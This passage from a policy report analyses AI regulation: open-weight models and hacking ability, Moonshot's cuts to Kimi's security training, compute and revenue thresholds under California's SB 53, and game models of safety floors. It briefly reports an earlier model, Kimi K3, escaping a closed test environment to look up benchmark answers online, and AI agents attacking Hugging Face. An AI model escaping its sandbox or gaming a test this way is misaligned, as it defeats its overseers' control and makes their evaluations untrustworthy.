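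Open models also help defenders. In the year's worst known incident, agents from OpenAI, a leading American laboratory, attacked Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### How Moonshot weakened Kimi before releasing it

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best-documented case of an open-weight developer deliberately limiting a dangerous skill. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the previous model, K3, had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of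 kinds of task.

Moonshot's model became better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in its general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

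| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the security material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score fell by only 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points that the new training had added over K3's score. Most of the skill apparently comes with being good at programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also train the model on security material again.

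Moonshot said it didn't want open weights to surpass the best hacking ability already available in a public model, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Outsiders can't verify that comparison because the test is Moonshot's own. Moonshot also argued that open access helps defenders, for example when they check old code that nobody has reviewed for security.

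The weights became public on 4 November. By Moonshot's own figures, an attacker who wanted the strongest open model for exploiting flaws could already have chosen DeepSeek's, so Moonshot's restraint had little effect on what attackers could do. This leakage among uncovered developers would have limited the effect of a much deeper cut too. The case does show that a developer outside California's main duties may take a precaution voluntarily. Moonshot's announcement doesn't make clear whether the company was imitating the American laboratories, as would be expected under the network model, or reacting to K3's escape.

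### What a regulator can still do

A developer permanently loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, so a regulator can then order it to do little about them. A European recall order could make a company take down its own files, but it wouldn't remove the copies on other people's machines.

Governments can do more before a developer publishes a model's weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before publishing the weights. Government testers could use such a period to examine the finished model and warn the owners of vulnerable software, even without the power to stop the release.

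Governments can also regulate companies that run open models for others. At four bits per parameter, the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3 take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a personal computer has, so many users will rent access from a hosting company. A government can require hosts in its territory to check customers or stop offering a particular model. That would affect a retailer in Ohio more than a criminal group that rents machines abroad. The House chairs propose using government purchasing instead, by keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

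Foreign developers are harder to regulate. The EU AI Act applies to them, but a company with no European staff, property or revenue can ignore a fine. The United States controls access to the advanced chips such a company needs, but some chips get past these controls. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin.

Duties on covered developers might indirectly slow some foreign rivals. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspect Z.ai made GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment, and the claim is unproven. If distillation is part of how foreign developers are catching up, requiring the largest developers to detect mass copying of their models' outputs would make catching up take longer.

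According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. A ban on American releases alone would have done little to limit access to the most capable open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public when Amazon released Ergo, a weaker model. Attackers could still have used Kimi if Ergo had been blocked, and American firms would have had one fewer alternative to it.

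### How much time the lag buys

Supporters of concentrated duties can accept most of this. New general abilities usually appear first in the strongest models, so examining a few developers closely shows everyone else what abilities to expect. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" in which defenders can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar models without safeguards. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" during which rules can be more targeted.

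Events in 2026 roughly fit this pattern. In April, AISI found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the results prompted international warnings. Lambert estimates that an open model reached a similar level about five months later.

How much those months are worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that open models reach an ability L months after closed ones, that defenders need d months to learn of the danger and start acting, and that they then fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every h months. When the open model arrives, the share still vulnerable is

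2^(−(L − d)/h).

With one month lost before anyone starts, the result is:

| Lag | Still vulnerable if half are fixed every month | Still vulnerable if half are fixed every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 89% |
| 4 months | 13% | 71% |
| 7 months | 2% | 50% |

Browser makers, which can update millions of computers automatically, may come close to the faster column. Hospitals with old equipment are closer to the slower column, or slower still. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A two-month lag gives slow defenders hardly any warning. A concentrated law would help them more if it came with money and staff for repairs.

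Published fixes can help attackers by showing where a vulnerability is. Firefox's developers publish fixes to its source code before most users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Some of these attacks required only that the victim visit a website. The delay that matters therefore lasts until users have installed the update, and rushing to publish fixes without delivering them could leave users worse off for a while.

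The reply is also weaker for the specialized models mentioned in Newsom's message. If a small biology laboratory trained a model with a dangerous skill that no frontier model had, examining OpenAI and Anthropic would give no warning of it. All the evidence on preparation time concerns hacking, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions from it about other abilities.

For general abilities, officials can get more warning before open models catch up than the published lags imply. Raschka measures the lag from a closed model's public release, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a laboratory alerted officials two months before launch and an open model caught up 64 days after it, officials would have about four months' warning. SB 53 only partly provides for this, because a company could finish a model, use it internally and launch it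 between two of its quarterly risk summaries. The state might then learn of a new ability from the transparency report on launch day, and would have only 64 days' warning if the next open model followed as quickly as Kimi did.

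## How developers and customers react to a line drawn by size

A developer may stay just below a size threshold, and customers may move to suppliers already below it. Some developers that the rules don't cover may adopt them anyway. The cost of complying may also affect which developers can compete. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the EU's enforcement powers date from August, so much of the evidence on these reactions must come from older rules that treat firms differently by size.

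### Staying below the line

If a company has trained a model above California's compute threshold and its revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million, it takes on all the duties of the upper tier from the next January. Economists call a sudden jump in cost like this a notch. Suppose the upper tier costs $3 million a year and a fifth of any extra revenue is profit. An extra $15 million in sales then covers the cost of compliance, so keeping revenue below $500 million makes sense only for a company that would otherwise take in between $500 million and $515 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in about two weeks.

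The compute threshold is easier to stay under, because training with slightly less compute makes a model hardly any worse. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues used, cutting a run's compute by 5% raises the reducible part of the model's loss by only 0.8%. Halving the compute raises that part by 11%, and cutting it to a tenth raises it by 43%. A developer therefore gives up little by staying under the line if it had planned to go just over, but a lot if it had planned to go far over.

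Under California's law, few developers have much to gain by keeping a model below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that has already trained one model above it keeps most of its duties however small its next model is. A start-up that crosses the threshold enters only the lower tier, which requires short reports and carries no civil penalty. The incentive is strongest for a rich company whose largest model is still close to the threshold. The EU classifies models one at a time, so developers face the incentive again with every new model.

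SB 53's rules on affiliates and fine-tuning also block the simplest ways for a developer to look smaller, such as splitting up the company or splitting training into stages. A developer can still train with less compute, dispute what counts, or misreport. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that measuring compute requires so many debatable choices that developers have a reason to pick the ones that keep a model below the line. Regulators, they argue, then have a reason to audit training records, which costs both sides money without making anything safer.

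That is a prediction, and so is the "regulatory cliff" that some observers fear, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Neither source names a developer that has held back to avoid a law. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, but it credits better algorithms and has been asking lawmakers to lower the threshold, which a company trying to stay below it would be unlikely to do. However, outsiders rarely know how much compute a model took, so a developer could stop just short of the threshold without anybody noticing.

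French labour law offers a much longer record. A French firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, create a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and report its labour contracts every month, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, and draws its main results from about 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly with size, following a power law. In France, there are more firms than expected with 49 employees and fewer than expected at every size from 50 up.

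Firms just below the line were also more likely to stay the same size. About 12% of firms with exactly 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. From the break in the pattern, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost a firm the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimate ranged from 0.7% to 5.9% when they tried other assumptions about how quickly a manager's effectiveness falls as the firm grows. In their model, no firm finds it worthwhile to have between 50 and 58 employees.

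The estimated loss to the French economy from its size threshold is 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. These national figures are a poor guide to the effects of AI regulation, because the French threshold affects thousands of firms and California's upper tier affects only a handful. The evidence that firms react to a threshold at all is more useful, but even that is disputed.

Tax returns contain the headcount an employer chooses to declare. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated headcount from payroll records, which list every job's start date, end date and hours and are much harder to manipulate. The spike in firms at 49 employees disappeared. Between 50% and 70% of firms declared fewer employees than they had, and the share rose sharply at 50. Firms with 50 employees were more likely to leave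 out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which is hard to explain as careless counting.

Declaring 49 employees had practical consequences. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25% to 60% where the declared headcount passed 49. Unions and employees relied on the declared figure because it was often the only public one. Garicano and colleagues also checked payroll records and still found a break at 50 in year-end headcounts, though a fainter one, while Askenazy and colleagues find none. If Askenazy and colleagues are right, many of the firms that seemed to be avoiding growth were growing without reporting it.

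For AI, misreporting is the worse of these two reactions. A developer that trains a smaller model gives up some capability, whereas one that misreports keeps the full model and drops the precautions. Revenue is hard to misreport because auditors check it. Training compute is easier to misreport, like the French headcount, because developers calculate it from their own records and few outsiders can repeat the calculation. Regular checks against data-centre or chip records would help reveal misreported compute, as payroll records helped researchers in France detect misreported headcounts.

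The effect of a size threshold also depends on whether its costs are one-time or recurring. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the French rule as a one-time cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees plus a payroll tax in every later period above the line. SB 53 imposes both kinds. Writing the first safety framework is mostly a one-time cost, which discourages a company from crossing the line. The yearly reviews and quarterly summaries recur, and only they give a company that has already crossed a reason to go back below it.

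### Moving business to uncovered suppliers

Customers may leave a covered developer if its duties make its products more expensive, slower to arrive or more likely to refuse a request. American companies do use uncovered suppliers. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports two examples that Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave on a podcast in July 2026. He said that Thinking Machines, a start-up run by Mira Murati, and the coding company Cursor had both taken Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data.

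Sacks did not say that regulation was the reason, and price is a more likely one. AISI's test attack cost about 71 times as much to run on Claude Opus 4.5 as on DeepSeek V4-Pro. If compliance costs a developer $3 million a year and its revenue is $10 billion, passing on the whole cost raises its prices by 0.03%, which is too little to make customers change supplier. Duties that delay a release by months, or make a model refuse more work, could have a much larger effect, but no American law yet imposes them.

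The clearest measurement of this kind of movement comes from American mortgages. After the financial crisis, regulators tightened the rules more for banks than for "shadow banks", which lend without taking deposits. The shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, asked how much of this growth came from regulation and how much from better technology.

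Buchak and colleagues studied four added burdens on traditional lenders, including higher capital requirements and lawsuits over mortgages. Each burden affected some parts of the country more than others, so they could compare how lending changed in heavily and lightly affected areas. Banks lent less where they faced more constraints, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the market, the researchers attribute roughly 60% of the shadow banks' growth to regulation and 30% to technology. An earlier draft put the shares at up to 55% and 35%, according to Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'*, so the split depends somewhat on the modelling. Some borrowers moved for reasons other than price, since online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more and apparently offered better service.

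Two differences suggest that business would move less in AI than in mortgages. Capital requirements raise the cost of every loan a bank makes, while a safety framework costs about the same whether a developer answers a million questions or a trillion. Mortgages are also much the same from one lender to another, but a customer who leaves the best AI model usually gets a weaker one.

Governments have less control over AI developers than over mortgage lenders, however. The online mortgage lenders relied almost entirely on support from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, so the government kept strong control over them even though bank regulators did not supervise them. The developer of an open-weight model needs no such support once people have downloaded the weights. The customers who move may also differ from those in mortgage lending. Rules on mortgage lending affected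 ordinary borrowers, whereas a duty to detect and refuse dangerous requests barely affects most AI customers but gives criminals a strong reason to leave. Market share could therefore change only slightly even if much of the harm moved to developers without that duty.

How much movement a law can tolerate depends on what happens after the move. Suppose a duty drives some risky activity away from covered developers, that a fraction λ of it reappears elsewhere, and that it does ρ times as much harm there. The duty still reduces harm overall if

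λ × ρ < 1.

If 60% of the activity reappears elsewhere and is equally harmful, the duty prevents 40% of the original harm. If that 60% is twice as harmful because the new supplier has no monitoring, harm rises by 20%. Seru (2019), who co-wrote the mortgage study, argues that any analysis of a banking rule has to cover both banks and shadow banks. An AI regulator that counted only refusals and account closures at covered developers would in effect treat λ and ρ as zero.

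### Adopting the rules voluntarily

Uncovered developers may also follow the covered ones, as the race model gives reason to hope. Some developers outside the leading group published safety plans well before California had a law. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Naver, G42 and Cohere were among those that had done so by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Magic, which was not one of the 16, had also published a policy.

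| Developer | Published | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Naver, a South Korean internet company | June 2024 | evaluations every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance |
| Magic, an American coding start-up | July 2024 | tests for dangerous abilities once a model passes a set score in coding |
| G42, an Emirati technology group | February 2025 | capability thresholds for biological and cyber threats, with matching safeguards |
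| Cohere, a Canadian developer for businesses | February 2025 | controls centred on risks to business customers |

In December 2024, 17 companies in China, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments through an industry alliance, promising safety teams, adversarial testing and data security. These commitments are less specific than a framework that lists dangerous abilities and the company's planned response to each. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a fuller framework, with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" as early warnings.

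SB 53 cannot have caused any of this, because Newsom signed it only in September 2025. Imitation probably shaped the content, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and the idea of linking safeguards to tested abilities came from documents like theirs. But the companies that signed in Seoul did so because governments asked them to, and several published their frameworks just before the deadline. The race model doesn't include this kind of diplomatic pressure.

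Developers may also adopt safety policies voluntarily to prepare for future laws. While Magic was writing its policy, the California Legislature was debating SB 1047, which would have required safety plans, and the EU's AI Act was about to enter into force. A developer that expects to cross a threshold in two years may find it cheaper to build its procedures gradually than all at once in the year the law first covers it. If this is the main motive, voluntary adoption should be most common among fast-growing companies near a threshold, and should fade if lawmakers raise the threshold or repeal the law.

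Brookings also expects pressure from customers and investors. Once reports and risk assessments become normal in purchasing, fundraising and acquisitions, start-ups may find it advantageous to produce them too. A bank that already receives a safety framework from OpenAI might ask Cohere for one. This pressure would affect companies that sell to large, cautious buyers, but hardly any of it would reach a laboratory that gives its weights away. Dune, the hypothetical developer with 9,000 dependent products and $20 million in revenue, has no contract with most of the firms that use its model, so it would lose no business from them by declining to produce these documents.

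The motives can also lead to different precautions. Business customers care most about leaks of their data and errors in their products, as Cohere's framework reflects. They have less reason to pay for protection against a biological attack that would mostly harm other people. A developer that prepares for SB 53 has to cover catastrophic risk, but may do only what the statute requires. Moonshot went beyond publishing a plan when it removed security material from Kimi's training. No law required this and no obvious customer demanded it, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell the motives apart.

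Voluntary promises carry some legal risk. A start-up that publishes a plan and then ignores it could face a suit like California's against OpenAI, while a prosecutor would have no such promise to cite against a start-up that never published a plan. Exempting small developers from the duty to have a plan may therefore expose the more conscientious ones to more legal risk than the rest.

### Whether the rules protect incumbents

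Sacks has argued for more than a year that Anthropic promotes safety laws to hold back its competitors. In October 2025 he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, shapes regulation to serve itself. The charge rests on a real feature of compliance costs, which is that many of them are fixed. If a framework, an evaluator and the staff to manage both cost $3 million a year, the burden looks like this:

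| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million (Dune) | 15% |
| $150 million (Cinder) | 2% |
| $500 million | 0.6% |
| $10 billion | 0.03% |

A uniform duty would thus favour the largest companies. But the table also supports a threshold. SB 53 puts its main costs on the companies in the bottom two rows and spares the others, so it is poorly suited to driving out start-ups.

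A line drawn by size could still help one large company against another. Brookings notes that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said the law largely matched what it already did. A company that already does what a law requires spends little to comply, while its less careful rivals spend more. This gives Anthropic an advantage, but the same thing happens whenever a law raises the worst performers to the standard of the best.

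Anthropic's draft federal bill treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. On 17 October 2026, Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he argued that the line is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models, and that well-funded laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

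He is right that a threshold of 10^25 operations on its own would reach start-ups. If cost rises in line with compute, a training run of that size cost around $10 million in 2024, a tenth of the cost of a run at California's threshold, and it gets cheaper every year. His claim about "most of Silicon Valley" is harder to believe. Epoch AI had found only 12 developers above 10^25 by mid-2025, and most start-ups rent or adapt a model instead of training one, so the claim would hold only if the law also covered companies that build on others' models.

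A revenue condition, or a limit to large developers like the one in Anthropic's June proposal, would answer much of the objection. Sacks's position that the duties could be reasonable for true frontier companies is a version of the case for concentrating them. He and Anthropic disagree about which companies the duties should cover. Sacks's factor of 100 counts against the line only if the law is meant to cover the newest models rather than every model above a fixed level of danger.

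Safety advocates, by contrast, criticized the same draft as too weak. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft reads as if Anthropic's business interests had won out over its safety concerns. Under the draft, the court deciding whether to block a model would not defer to the government's view, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Hashim quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it worries about enforcement against everyone.

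This criticism is in tension with Sacks's. If evaluators compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits, as Charlie Bullock predicts, a small developer can buy a cheap audit too, and the bill does less to protect incumbents. The bill could still serve Anthropic by replacing stricter state laws with rules the company can easily satisfy. Preventing that kind of capture would take a stronger law, rather than the narrower one that would address the kind Sacks describes.

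Neither side has produced a measured cost. EconoTimes gives no figures for Sacks's claim, and there seems to be no published account of what SB 53 costs a company. The cost must depend heavily on the duty. Posting a framework and filing summaries might take a few employees. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework behind its draft, also asks frontier developers to secure their whole development environment, and names well-resourced governments among the likely attackers. That protection could cost far more than $3 million a year, and a small laboratory might be unable to afford it.

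In July Sacks raised a different threat to competition. He said that labelling Chinese open-weight models as products of stolen intellectual property would discourage Americans from building on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". Such a rule could hurt small companies badly even if it placed no duty on them, because it would take away cheap models they could build on. Compliance costs are only one way regulation can favour incumbents, and probably not the most powerful.

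In a reply to Sacks in August, Fortune (2026) pointed out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But an industry can thrive with very few firms in it, so this doesn't show whether the rules protect those firms. The older size-based rules are more direct evidence, and the less regulated firms gained under them. In the French model with flexible wages, small firms' profits rose by about 7% because they hired at lower wages and were exempt from the duties, while large firms' profits fell by more than 1%. In American mortgages, the less regulated lenders gained market share.

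The firms most at risk are those about to outgrow their exemption. If a threshold keeps a successful challenger small, it protects larger firms from competition. French firms that stay at 49 employees may be an example, if their reported headcounts are accurate. A fast-growing AI company is unlikely to stop growing at $499 million to save $3 million, but it might if crossing the line also brought expensive security duties or gave the government legal power to delay its releases.

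### When an exemption is worth having

Economists have a simple test for exemptions, which William Brock and David Evans developed in the 1980s in their work on tiered regulation. A regulator should exempt a firm when the cost of compliance exceeds the harm that compliance would prevent. Let F be the fixed cost of complying, v the extra cost per unit of the firm's activity, and h the harm prevented per unit. Covering a firm of size q is worthwhile if

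hq > F + vq, that is, if q > F / (h − v),

provided that h is larger than v. Small firms fall below this size because the fixed cost is the same for everyone while the benefit grows with q. A restaurant inspection works roughly like this, since a restaurant with twice as many diners can poison twice as many people.

If q is revenue and F is $3 million, a threshold of $500 million is right when h − v is 0.6 cents per dollar. No one in California's government appears to have made this calculation. A more serious problem is that SB 53 is about rare single disasters, and the risk of those doesn't grow steadily with revenue. A framework that costs $3 million a year pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.3 percentage points. That condition doesn't depend on the developer's revenue, so this test favors covering Cinder, which has the world's most capable model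 and $150 million in revenue, over Boreal, which has an ordinary model and $80 billion.

The test supports exempting the many developers whose models could not cause such a disaster, because even a cheap duty on them would prevent almost no harm of this kind. Compute identifies these developers better than revenue does. Revenue is instead relevant to who should pay. If a duty on Cinder is worth more to the public than it costs but would ruin the company, the state could pay for the evaluation instead of waiving it.

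The simple test also assumes that the rules don't change a firm's size. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, extended the theory to firms that change their output or enter the market in response to the rules. Exempt firms may then cause a disproportionate share of the harm, because they take fewer precautions and because the exemption shifts harmful activity to them. Kaplow found that higher compliance costs do not always justify a higher exemption threshold, although the simple test implies that they do.

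He also found that the incentive to shrink below a threshold can be too weak or too strong. A firm that shrinks to escape a rule drops its precautions, which harms the public, but it also does less of the risky activity, which helps. The firm ignores both effects when deciding whether to shrink. When an AI developer close to a compute threshold shrinks to avoid it, the public gains very little, because a model trained with 5% less compute is almost as capable, and loses every precaution the law would have required. The incentive is therefore probably too strong near the threshold. Lawmakers could weaken it by phasing duties in, so that developers just above the threshold have only a light duty, such as filing an incident report, and more demanding duties apply only well above it.

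## Duties on model makers and duties on those who build on their models

Size thresholds distinguish among companies that train models, but many AI products come from downstream developers, which adapt models they did not train. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) gives the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data and sell the results as assistants for lawyers. If such an assistant invents a court case, the fault may lie in OpenAI's training, in the later fine-tuning, or in the way a law firm uses the product. Lawmakers have to decide which of these companies must prevent such errors, and a duty on one can change how much the others do to prevent them.

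### A game between a model maker and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this problem with a game between two companies, a model maker and a specialist that builds on its model. Unlike the race game, this one has no rivals or imitation, and both companies plan ahead. A regulator first announces minimum safety levels, or floors, for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to share revenue. Next, the model maker raises the technology's safety from zero to β₀, and the specialist raises it further, to β₁.

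In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay r for each unit of it in the finished product. The model maker receives a share δ of that revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds:

model maker's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

In an example constructed for this report, r = 2, δ is fixed at 0.5, and both cost coefficients are 1. The model maker then earns β₁ − β₀², and the specialist earns β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

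The specialist moves last, so the solution starts with its choice. Adding an amount x of safety brings it x in revenue and costs x². Its profit is highest when the marginal cost, 2x, equals the marginal revenue, 1, so it adds 0.5 whatever level it starts from. The model maker can predict this, so it knows that each unit it invests raises final safety by one unit. The same calculation leads it to invest 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

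Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.9 for the specialist alone, below the 1.0 the product already reaches. If the model maker invests nothing, the law forces the specialist to supply the whole 0.9. That costs the specialist 0.81 and leaves it a profit of 0.09, which is still better than walking away. The model maker earns 0.9 without investing, compared with 0.75 if it continues, so it stops and final safety falls to 0.9.

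A floor of 0.6 on the model maker alone works better. The specialist still adds 0.5, and final safety rises to 1.1. The model maker earns 1.1 − 0.36 = 0.74, slightly less than before, and the specialist earns 1.1 − 0.25 = 0.85.

With floors of 0.6 on the model maker and 1.2 on the specialist, each company has to add 0.6. Final safety is 1.2, and each earns 1.2 − 0.36 = 0.84, more than it would with no rule.

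| Safety floors | Model maker adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Model maker earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| specialist 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| model maker 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| model maker 0.6, specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| specialist 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |

The last row shows that a strict floor on the specialist alone can produce the same safety as the pair of floors. The model maker then invests only enough to keep the specialist from walking away, and the specialist earns nothing. The two companies spend a total of 1.21, compared with 0.72 under the pair. The floor on the model maker therefore adds no safety here, but it makes the same safety much cheaper and shares the cost between the companies.

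Both companies earn more under the pair of floors, but a voluntary agreement on those levels would fail because the specialist would break it. Once the model maker has invested 0.6, the specialist earns 0.85 by adding 0.5 and only 0.84 by adding the promised 0.6. If the specialist adds 0.5, the model maker earns 0.74, less than with no agreement, so it has no reason to go first. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" here and suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. This explanation is more innocent than Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, though both can be true of the same company.

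### How general the result is

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs and any fixed split that gives both companies some revenue, a safety floor set just below the level the specialist would have reached anyway can make the product less safe. They also prove that a suitable pair of floors, one for each company and slightly above what it would have chosen, raises safety and both companies' profits.

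In the example, any floor on the specialist between 0.75 and 1.0 lowers safety. The range depends on how the companies share revenue. If the model maker receives 20%, only floors between 0.9 and 1.0 lower safety, but if it receives 80%, the range starts at about 0.61. A model maker with a large share has more to gain by letting the specialist pay for safety.

The gains from paired floors also have a limit. Floors of 1 and 2 would give each company a profit of 1.0, the highest they can both reach. Floors of 2 and 4 would leave both with no profit, and anything stricter would end the product.

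Customers in this version pay only for safety, so Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies could invest in performance. Weak floors on the specialist again lowered safety under all three bargaining rules they tried. Floors that fell about equally on both companies could raise the profits of both. When they varied how costly it was to improve safety and performance together, a floor on the specialist alone led the model maker to invest only in performance. A real laboratory seems more likely to do that than to give up investing altogether.

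A badly placed rule can reduce safety more when many products depend on the same model. Suppose three identical specialists use the model in the example on the same terms. One investment improves all three products, so the model maker invests 1.5 and each product reaches a safety of 2.0. But a floor of only about 1.26 on the specialists is enough to make the model maker cut back, and safety then falls to the floor. The loss is up to 37%, compared with at most 25% with one specialist. This supports putting duties on developers who are influential in the sense that many others build on their models, which is different from having many rivals.

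### Why another model finds no such effect

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion about the weak floor. In Tsoy's economic model, one model maker supplies several competing firms, which bear the cost when the AI gives bad advice or offends a customer. The firms do less safety training when the model maker does more, but the total never falls. A floor on either the firms or the model maker never reduces total investment in safety. However, a very strict floor can lead firms to stop using the AI model or the model maker to leave the market.

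Tsoy attributes the contrast to Laufer and colleagues' model having quadratic costs and no downstream competition or explicit bargaining. The form of the contract seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the model maker receives a share of revenue fixed in advance, so it loses nothing when the specialist's costs rise. In Tsoy's game, the model maker invests first and then negotiates a fee that depends on what the model is worth to each firm after safety costs. A safer model saves the firms money, so the model maker can charge them for part of the saving.

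Changing only the contract in the earlier example supports this reading. The specialist now keeps all the revenue and pays the model maker a fixed fee, agreed once the model exists, equal to half the specialist's surplus. With no rule, the model maker invests 0.5 and earns 0.75, while the specialist adds 1.0. Under a floor of 1.4, just below the unregulated total of 1.5, a model maker that invested nothing would earn only 0.42, so it keeps investing even though there is still only one specialist and costs are still quadratic.

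In practice, according to Qian and colleagues, model makers usually charge by how much data a customer uses for fine-tuning and how much text the finished model processes. If a model is expensive to make safe, a large bank may be able to negotiate a lower price, but a start-up that pays the listed price probably can't. The harmful floor is therefore more plausible for small customers.

Tsoy finds a different reason to put duties on model makers. They may invest too little in safety because each firm that builds on their models pays for only part of the benefit it receives. The firms would gain from paying for more safety together, but they negotiate separately. Moving existing liability from the firms to the model maker would leave investment the same, since the model maker would pass the cost back through higher fees. A minimum level of safety or a subsidy would change investment. Tsoy's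 analysis excludes catastrophic risks, though, which are the main concern of the American frontier laws.

### Free models and weak enforcement

The specialist in the example could also switch to a free open-weight model. If that model brought in the same revenue, the specialist could start from a safety level of zero, add 1.0 itself and earn 1.0, more than in any row of the table. A floor on the commercial model maker would then have no effect, and safety would be 1.0 instead of 1.1. A floor of 1.2 on the specialist would still apply whichever model it used. With the floors in place, the specialist would no longer gain by switching to an open model that brought in 10% less.

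The developer of the free model receives no share of revenue, so in this game it has no reason to invest in safety. A floor of 0.6 would cost it 0.36 and bring in nothing, so it would withdraw the model instead of complying. Real developers of open models have other motives, such as reputation, attracting staff or selling related services. But a duty that costs a company with paying customers little could still end some free releases, including Dune's.

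Both models also assume that regulators can measure safety and enforce the floors perfectly. The example shows how much enforcement matters. Under the pair of floors, the specialist would gain only 0.01 by ignoring its duty, so a small expected penalty would deter it. Under the floor of 0.9 on the specialist alone, with the model maker investing nothing, the specialist would gain 0.16 by ignoring the rule and adding only 0.5 to safety. Final safety would then be 0.5, half of what the companies achieve with no law.

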